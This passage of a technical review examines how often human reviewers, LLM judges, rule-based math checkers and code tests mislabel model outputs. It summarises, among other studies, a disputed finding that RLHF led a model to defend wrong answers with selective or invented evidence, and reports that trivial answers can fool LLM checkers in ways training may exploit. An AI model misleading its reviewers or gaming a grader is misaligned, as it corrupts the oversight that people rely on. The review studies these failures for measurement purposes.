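For each pair, Song and colleagues found 15 others with similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated the probability of the human label, first with no example and then with each of the 15 in turn. They averaged the changes in log-probability, compared the result with the same figure for the neighboring pairs, and flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme values in either direction. At one extreme, the label looks ordinary by itself but unlikely beside similar pairs. At the other, the model gives the label a low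 probability without examples, and the examples raise it only partway.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each flagged pair, along with the neighbor that had most lowered the label's probability, for objectively wrong labels. It judged the flagged pair's own label wrong in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for randomly chosen pairs. In one flagged pair, a user who had been drinking asked whether to drive, and the label favored a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that advised taking a bus or an Uber.

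If 18.4% of the benchmark's labels were reversed, a perfect labeler would score only 81.6%. One that chose the better response in 90% of pairs, with mistakes unrelated to the faulty labels, would score about 75%. But Gemini's verdicts are a weak basis for this correction, because other models often disagreed with them. When Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same flagged pairs, any two of the three models agreed on 60–68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%.

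This agreement is only slightly better than chance. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, any two of them would still have agreed on 53–57% of comparisons. Song and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the models differ mainly in how strict they are. If strictness were the only difference, Gemini and Llama would disagree on about 3% of comparisons and Gemini and Claude on about 13%, but the observed disagreement was 32–40%.

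Gemini reported 191 wrong labels, including those on neighboring pairs, and the most credible are the 38 that all three arbiters confirmed. When three language models were asked to choose the better response, they disagreed with the human label on 87–95% of these 38, compared with 35–39% across the benchmark. But they also disagreed with 53–61% of the labels on flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. The search had therefore picked out labels that language models tend to reject, and the models' agreement may partly reflect shared habits. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels, so the 31.5% and 18.4% show that the search finds labels Gemini disputes, but not how many of those labels people got wrong.

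### Reviewers who miss a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people on pairs from the same benchmark. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus as the "morning star". When shown the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised its information as specific and accurate.

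This does not mean that 91% of their original choices were wrong. The swap came after the choice, and the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Language models classified the written reasons and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. During or after the task, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The result is more useful as a warning against treating a plausible written explanation as good evidence that a label is right. Participants' reasons for swapped choices were as long as their reasons for real ones and took as much time to write.

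In the experiment, participants' choices matched the benchmark's existing labels in only 56.1% of cases. If every pair had one better response, and the participants and the original annotators each identified it independently and equally often, each would have been right about 67% of the time. A perfect labeler would then match only about 67% of the labels. Some of the pairs may have had no better response, in which case the disagreement would reflect taste as well as error.

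### Approval of convincing wrong answers

The responses themselves may also affect how often reviewers err. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems with known solutions. The study compared answers from a model before and after RLHF. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

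This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But it is still unclear how large the effect is in ordinary training, and the 2024 figures shouldn't be used to estimate it.

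If reviewers approve convincing wrong answers, both of the labeler's measured error rates will be off. A labeler that correctly flags such an answer is counted as raising a false alarm, while one that passes it is counted as right. Changing the model that writes the responses could then change the reviewers' error rates too, even if the labeler and the reviewing instructions stay the same.

### Experts with different standards

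Better-qualified reviewers do not always agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts. They first spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating guide and discussing their differences, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness.

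The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The other two terms in the denominator represent differences in how strict raters are overall and the remaining inconsistency in their ratings. The ICC is 1 if the raters agree on the score for every response and the scores differ between responses. If it is near 0, we can learn almost nothing from a single rating about how one response compares with another. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI system) to 0.295 for active listening. Their ratings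 differed more on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD.

A low ICC can arise because the responses are all of similar quality, but that doesn't explain the scores for boundaries, where two psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave scores spread over 3, 4 and 5.

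A labeler that copied the more lenient psychiatrist's scores and passed every response with at least a 3 would make no errors by that psychiatrist's standard, but would miss at least 332 bad responses by the stricter psychiatrist's. The gap comes from an unsettled question about what an AI system owes its users, so neither figure measures the labeler's skill.

Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the disagreements reflect coherent clinical philosophies rather than careless rating. Wu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about explanations people give afterwards, but the strict psychiatrist's explanation fits the scores, since very few responses included the reminder.

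The cause is less clear in a study of weather reports. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked three meteorologists to label each of 100 claims from one report as supported by another report, contradicted by it or neither. Each pair of meteorologists agreed on 46–57% of the claims. GPT-OSS-120B, an LLM judge given the same definitions, agreed with the individual meteorologists on 37%, 57% and 63% of claims. Its measured error rate could be as low as 37% or as high as 63%, depending on which meteorologist's labels were the reference. With only 100 claims, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

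For 10–14% of the claims, one meteorologist in a pair chose "supported" and the other chose "contradicted". Yu and colleagues don't report interviews about these cases, so we can't tell whether someone misread the report or the claim was ambiguous. More careful reading would fix a mistake, but an ambiguous claim needs a better definition.

### Checking the reference

Extra reviewers help most when their mistakes are independent. In the gate example, if three reviewers with the same error rates read every response and the majority decides, the measured miss rate falls from 34% to about 12%, close to the true 10%. The meteorologists' labels show a similar benefit. GPT-OSS agreed with individual meteorologists on an average of 52% of claims, and with their majority label on 63%. Using a majority of three LLM judges as well raised agreement to 67%, although one of those judges, Mistral, reached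 66% alone.

Averaging ratings also makes them more reliable. If a single rating has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging the boundaries ratings of three psychiatrists raises the figure from 0.087 to only 0.22. Reaching 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" in the same guideline, would take 32 psychiatrists. Even then, the average would hide their disagreement, since a 4 from one school of thought and a 2 from the other average to a 3 that represents neither. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve such disagreements. A developer could report a labeler's error rates separately for each standard, or decide whether responses must include the reminder and check for it separately.

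Adding more annotators doesn't remove a mistake they all make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

Adjudication, in which another person re-examines disputed cases, takes much less work than having everyone read everything. In the gate example, an accurate adjudicator would need to reread only the 216 responses that the reviewer rejected and the gate passed. This would show that 171 of them were good and bring the measured miss rate down to 9.6%. It would not find bad responses that both the reviewer and the gate accepted, so the adjudicator also has to read a sample of cases where the two agree.

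Selvam and Ghosh included such cases in their review. For every case, their reviewer checked separately whether the reference label was right and whether the judge's verdict was right according to the source. This distinguishes false alarms from cases where the judge found a different real error or the label was wrong. The reviewer found no missed errors among 31 answers that both the label and the judge had treated as error-free. Three of nine apparent misses came from labels that had wrongly recorded the answer as adopting the planted claim.

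A third remedy is to mix items of known quality into the reviewers' queue to measure the reviewers' own error rates. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of the responses that a labeler passed, 80% of the known-good items, and 10% of the known-bad ones. The estimated share of good responses among those the labeler passed is then (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 71%. An estimated 29% are therefore bad, although the reviewers rejected 40%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to the reviewers instead of the labeler.

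The known items need to resemble the rest of the queue, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them. If the known-good items are unusually easy to approve, the correction will count reviewers' mistaken rejections as the labeler's errors. The adjustment can matter even with expert reviewers, since software maintainers in a study described later approved only 68% of known-good code.

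## Audits of automatic answer checkers in mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to measure false alarms and misses separately, because whether two answers are equal doesn't depend on who is reading. A researcher who rewrites a correct answer of 0.5 as 1/2 knows the checker should still accept it, without relying on a reviewer who may also be wrong. In psychiatry, by contrast, two experts can reasonably disagree about a response.

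### From a boxed answer to a label

Training prompts in mathematics usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker finds the last box, reads its content as a number or fraction, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. Other checkers tidy the text of both answers and compare them character by character, or use algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal. If the reference is 1/3, a checker that compares characters rejects a response of 12/36, which a checker that compares values would accept.

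Automatic checkers can make mistakes at each step. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers describe comparing several rule-based checkers and dropping two after inspecting samples by hand. They warn that parsing a reference answer can change the expression. Math-Verify, an open-source library they used extensively, can also err on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

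The verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and responses with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the checker rejects one of the four. The three accepted responses get an $A_i$ of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training discourages the rejected correct response as strongly as the wrong ones.

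A developer can also turn the verdicts into preference pairs, with an accepted response preferred over a rejected one. If the checker's only error was rejecting a correct response, both responses are correct, and if its only error was accepting a wrong one, both are wrong. The label is reversed only when the checker makes both errors in the same pair.

### Rewrites that are equal by construction

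*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes, such as adding a full stop at the end, preserve the mathematical meaning, so any rejection is a false alarm. Others, such as adding one to a number, make the answer wrong, so any acceptance is a miss. The study ran four checkers on the changed answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify. The default reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker is a string normalizer, which standardizes the text before comparing characters. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then an algebraic one.

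| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 equivalent answers | Largest source of failures, among forms it claims to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | about 87% | spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
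| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

Each rate in Xin's range of 53.8% to 95.2% leaves out the forms that the checker does not claim to handle, although Xin describes the range as a result on identical inputs. The middle column includes those forms, using the paper's own counts. With them included, the string normalizer no longer leads, because it rejects every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set or interval.

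The cascade accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict. Its only failures were crashes, including one on every unreduced fraction. If the pipeline gives a reward of 0 when the checker crashes, these failures become false alarms. Fixing them requires a more robust parser rather than the rule changes that the string normalizer needs.

A trailing full stop or line break caused most of the failures in both Math-Verify configurations. Both accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A developer could fix this with a line or two of code.

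However, the 93.0% figure depends on the mix of answers in the test. About half of the equivalent answers differed from the original only in spaces or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, but the sets and intervals contributed few failures because there were only 634 of them. A checker that extracts only the content of a box will also discard a full stop after the box. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain these changes in equal proportions, so the audit shows which forms a checker mishandles but not how often it will mishandle them in use.

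Two thousand of the reference answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the source collections. Without them, acceptance was 87.8% for the string normalizer, 88.3% for the cascade, 84.1% for Math-Verify with LaTeX and 57.5% for Math-Verify with plain expressions. The paper says that removing the synthetic answers preserves the ordering, but the top two checkers changed places. The more important result still holds, that the settings of a single library can greatly change the score. The two Math-Verify configurations gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent answers.

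A response can also be wrong when it equals the reference answer in value. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 is wrong even though it equals the reference answer, 1/3. A checker that compares the two answers without using the question cannot detect this error.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The cascade also made the audit's clearest misses. Its numerical comparison accepts an answer $x$ if it is close enough to the reference $y$ in relative terms:

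$$\frac{|x-y|}{|y|} \le 10^{-4}$$

Such a tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, but it can accept wrong answers to counting problems, where the answer is a whole number. If the reference is 5,000, the checker rejects 5,001, which is off by 0.02%. If the reference is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is off by exactly 0.01%. With a reference of 1,000,000, it accepts any answer within 100.

Xin found this step in the cascade, which rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected them all. The cascade passed 16.0% of off-by-one answers over the whole test, but that rate depends only on how many references were 10,000 or more. The tolerance would accept no off-by-one answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, but would accept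 all of them on a set of counting problems with answers of 10,000 or more. A developer could avoid this by requiring exact equality when the reference is a whole number.

### False alarms on real model outputs

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the reference answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake in the models' judgments.

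That manual check covered only answers that both language models had accepted. It missed any correct answers that either model rejected, so 38.5% is more likely to be too low than too high. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

Of the responses that the checker rejected, 38.5% were correct, so the precision of its flags was 61.5%. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of model-generated responses and Xin cites it as a false-negative rate. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, must be much lower. The model wrote about a million responses. If nearly all of the responses that the checker accepted were correct, it rejected 87,000 of about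 860,000 correct answers, or about 10%.

This estimate fits the results of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of rule-based and model-based checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the study found that rule-based checkers in mathematics had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Recall here is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so the average false-alarm rate is 7% to 14%. A precision of at least 0.99 means that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

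The miss rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that pass, can be higher than that 1%. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are correct and 90% of those pass. Then 72 correct answers pass, and a precision of 0.99 allows about 0.73 wrong answers to pass with them, which is up to 3.6% of the 20 wrong answers.

The checkers performed much worse on general science questions, where answers vary more in form. Recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, meaning that they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers. Rules written for numbers and formulas do not cover the many ways to state a scientific result.

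### A model in place of the rules

Cai and colleagues also count the errors that a rule-based checker and a language model made when grading Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, which is equal. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that miscopied the question and ended in a string of empty boxes.

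The paper gives these counts as 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% of all 500 answers. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without saying that they are shares of all the answers, which understates the error rates. At least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were correct. If both labelers received the same answers, the rule-based checker rejected at least 16% of the correct ones, and the language model at least 24%. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model passed at least 40% of those. Cai and colleagues report 52% accuracy for this model on the same benchmark. If 52% of these answers were correct, the three error rates are 20%, 31% and 70%.

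These results aren't enough to conclude that rules reject too much and models accept too much, because the comparison can't separate the effect of using a model from the effect of leaving out the reference answer. The paper describes giving the language model the problem and the solution, but doesn't mention a reference answer. Without one, the model would be a judge and not a checker, and judges without a reference also passed many wrong solutions in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues.

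*From Accuracy to Robustness* gives its model-based checkers a reference answer along with the extracted answer, and asks them only to judge whether the two are mathematically equivalent. One version of the prompt also includes the question. The instructions are to return 0 for a nonsensical answer such as a random string, a precaution against the kind of mistake that the empty boxes caused.

Gupta and Joshi report that in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, simple patterns deceived checkers that write out their reasoning in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that only output a classification held up well. They also cite a study in which answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the average miss rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Few ordinary responses look like this, so these rates measure a weakness that training may exploit, not the checkers'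 usual performance.

A model-based checker can still work better than a rule-based one when rules cannot cover the possible answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the rule-based Math-Verify with 13 model-based checkers on 168 difficult items, and also trained language models with each type of checker. It found that a strong model-based checker mattered most when the answers were hard to verify.

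### A reward model that rejects too much

AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is a counterexample to the idea that models accept too many wrong answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimate how often existing reward models reverse the correct verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that the estimates for AceMath were 2.0% of wrong answers accepted and 39.2% of correct answers rejected. However, the wrong answers in the calibration set were synthetically corrupted, and these may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

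AceMath's two error rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 2.3. If its scores followed the two bell curves of signal detection theory, lowering the passing score would bring both error rates to about 12% without changing the model. Its strictness may therefore be partly due to the choice of threshold, and a lower threshold could have made it lenient.

### What decides the direction of the errors

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules, tests or a model. The mathematics audits support this. A checker that compares characters rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference, while one that allows a numerical tolerance accepts wrong answers that fall within it. The cascade uses both kinds of comparison, and all the wrong answers it accepted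 were due to the tolerance its author chose.

The builder's influence is also visible in the two Math-Verify configurations, which share most of their code but disagree on half of the equivalent answers. Among model-based checkers, Gupta and Joshi report that specialized ones are more accurate than general language models but fail to recognize some valid forms of an answer. (Software tests tend to pass wrong programs, but in one study they cite, most of the tests that language models wrote to repair this were defective and rejected correct code.)

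The type of checker still gives a reasonable first guess about which kind of error it will make. In all three studies of real answers, most of the errors made by rule-based checkers were false alarms. The evidence on model-based checkers is weaker because the studies differ in whether the model had a reference answer, how strong the model was, and whether anyone was trying to deceive it.

### Errors that change with the answering model

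All of these rates depend on both the checker or judge and the answers it graded. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answers matter. Fifteen language models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, as well as questions in two other fields, and then the same models judged the answers without a reference answer.

As a judge of mathematics answers, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the increase doesn't come from differences in the problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three fields.

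Zhou and colleagues argue that strong models' mistakes are harder for a judge to spot because they are of a different kind. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can spot. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks like a correct one. A language model that classified the solutions found fewer surface errors in those from stronger models. This supports the explanation, but no direct test has confirmed it.

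Part of the increase could also come from errors in the reference labels, which relied on Math-Verify with a language model as a second opinion. If a strong model answers 90% of problems correctly and the labels wrongly reject 2% of its correct answers, about 15% of the answers labeled wrong are in fact correct. A judge that accepts all of these and has a true miss rate of 32% would appear to miss only about 42% of wrong answers, so labeling errors at this rate cannot explain a miss rate of 83%.

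False alarms became slightly rarer as the answering models improved, but much more common as the problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. The judges often compared answers with a solution they had worked out themselves, which was more often wrong on hard problems. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false alarms contained such a mistake.

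A stronger judge did not solve the problem. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers passed and the share of wrong answers flagged) leveled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o also had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge when strong models wrote the answers. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current judges may do much better, although the pattern also held in additional tests with reasoning models and a 235-billion-parameter model.

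A rule-based checker does not depend on how plausible a solution looks, so this mechanism shouldn't affect it. Its error rate can still change with the choice of problems. Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 hard problems, selected because only one of an earlier model's four answers passed. False alarms made up about 20% of all responses, compared with roughly 9% in their original audit. A problem looks hard if the checker rejects correct answers to it, so this kind of selection favors problems on which the checker is least accurate.

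For a judge without a reference, a change this large would badly distort the Rogan–Gladen correction, which needs stable error rates. Suppose a developer tests the judge on a weak model and finds that it rejects 5% of correct answers and passes 32% of wrong ones. A new model then answers 85% of the problems correctly, but the judge now passes 83% of its wrong answers. The judge therefore passes 93% of the new model's answers overall. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 97%, so the developer would conclude that 3% of the answers are wrong when 15% are.

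## Outputs that passed automated tests and failed human review

Code can be correct in many different ways, so automated checkers usually run it rather than compare it with a reference. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers long used to compare coding models, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives an issue, such as a bug report, and the code from before the fix. It then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the patch must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the patch broke anything else.

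The tests come from the pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers merge or reject) that originally fixed the issue. Its author wrote them with one solution in mind, so they may omit a case that another solution gets wrong, or depend on a detail that another correct solution lacks. They also don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, which maintainers care about.

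### Maintainers review passing patches

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how much of this passing code maintainers would accept (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 passing patches, and the other 31 appear to be failing patches that the maintainers reviewed as a check.

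The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones, although METR notes they may have guessed from the style. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

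The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automated grader's pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' merge rate (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the automated grader.

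Five models each attempted 95 issues, and 265 of their patches passed the tests, an average pass rate of about 56%. The unadjusted gap between the pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was larger, at 34.9 percentage points, so the maintainers accepted about 21 of every 100 attempts, or 37% of the patches that passed.

### How much depends on the human baseline

METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction for reviewers who never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share $a$ of the bad patches, the share of good ones among those that passed the tests is

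$$g = \frac{0.37 - a}{0.68 - a}$$

If the reviewers accept none of the bad patches ($a = 0$), 54% of the passing patches are good. If they accept a tenth of the bad ones, the good share falls to 47%. About half are bad in either case, so this result doesn't depend on the reviewers being perfect.

The small number of human patches matters more. With 47 patches, the 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. If the baseline were at the lower end, the gap would shrink to about 17 points, and 31% of the patches that passed would be bad. At the upper end, those figures would be about 30 points and 54%. The human patches had also gone through review before the projects merged them, and the maintainers may have recognized some of them, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

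The maintainers also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, compared with about 57% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, according to METR's unadjusted figures. Dividing the AI rate by the human rate suggests that about a third of the passing AI patches fell short of this lower standard. Some of the rejected patches must therefore have been nearly acceptable.

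The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether pytest's standards are higher or its reviewer was stricter.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. A patch might fail to fix the issue, break other code, or be poorly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which tests are meant to catch. Even a perfect set of tests would not detect the style problems, but passing a patch that has them is still a grading error if the goal is code that a project will merge.

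Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. The main change with Opus 4 was that more patches passed the tests but had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

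METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study that estimated how much work a rejected patch still needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 patches and found none ready to merge. Among the four that had passed the tests, one had a functional fault, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task. These estimates are rough and cover very few patches, but they show that a rejected output can still save time.

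The main limitation of the 2026 study is that each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR does not rule out that the models could pass review with feedback or better instructions. The study used one agent setup and part of one benchmark, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The Decoder reports that co-author Joel Becker expects even two- to tenfold gaps to close quickly, because AI capabilities double every three to six months.

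METR's evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' merge rates is widening is weaker than its evidence for the size of the gap. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

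METR also converted the scores into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so these estimates depend heavily on extrapolation.

### Newer models and other graders

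A study of security bugs suggests that narrow tests still overstate the quality of newer models' work. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University asked coding agents to fix 112 real vulnerabilities. Many security benchmarks check only whether the input that triggered a crash still does so. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix in only about 61%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

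A patch for one PHP bug could stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP should accept. Only the maintainers' test for the fix distinguished such a patch from a proper repair. That test was also automated, and the benchmark recorded one agent's correct fix as a failure because the agent had added a new test that clashed with the maintainers' test file.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has instead tried to turn maintainers' judgment into grading criteria. Maintainers from 36 projects wrote the tasks and criteria, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest subset, at 13.4%. That score isn't an update of METR's estimate, because it covers only the hardest tasks and isn't limited to patches that pass ordinary tests.

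### Stronger tests for the same patches

Part of METR's gap comes from wrong code that passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this error without maintainer review by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for code that the original tests did not reach. It then produced subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. It also loosened tests that depended too closely on the original solution.

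Thirty leading agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth.

Yu and colleagues count all these rejections as errors in the patches, but their own example is debatable. One issue in the web framework Django was a request to change how a database password reaches another program. The original solution converted the password to text, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. Those patches passed the original test, which used only a text password, and failed a new test that used other kinds. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the failures could reflect either a bug that the old test missed or a new requirement that nobody requested.

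In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers used language models and counterexamples to flag incorrect patches that had passed the tests of another collection, SWE-Gym. Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 of the flagged patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 incorrect and the other 12, so some of the flagged patches may have been acceptable code.

### Tests that reject correct code

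OpenAI's audits of the same kind of benchmark found many errors in the other direction, where tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026, the company reported on 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

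In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the problem description. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark tested all three after describing only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

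When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three developers examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to find such faults, but they missed these. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, points out that the review looked for tests that reject valid patches but not for tests that accept wrong ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the final problems were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

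Models sometimes pass a faulty test because they memorized the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible with only the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced it in about version 4.1. In such cases, the label depends partly on whether the training data contained the project's history, which has no bearing on how well the model can fix new bugs.
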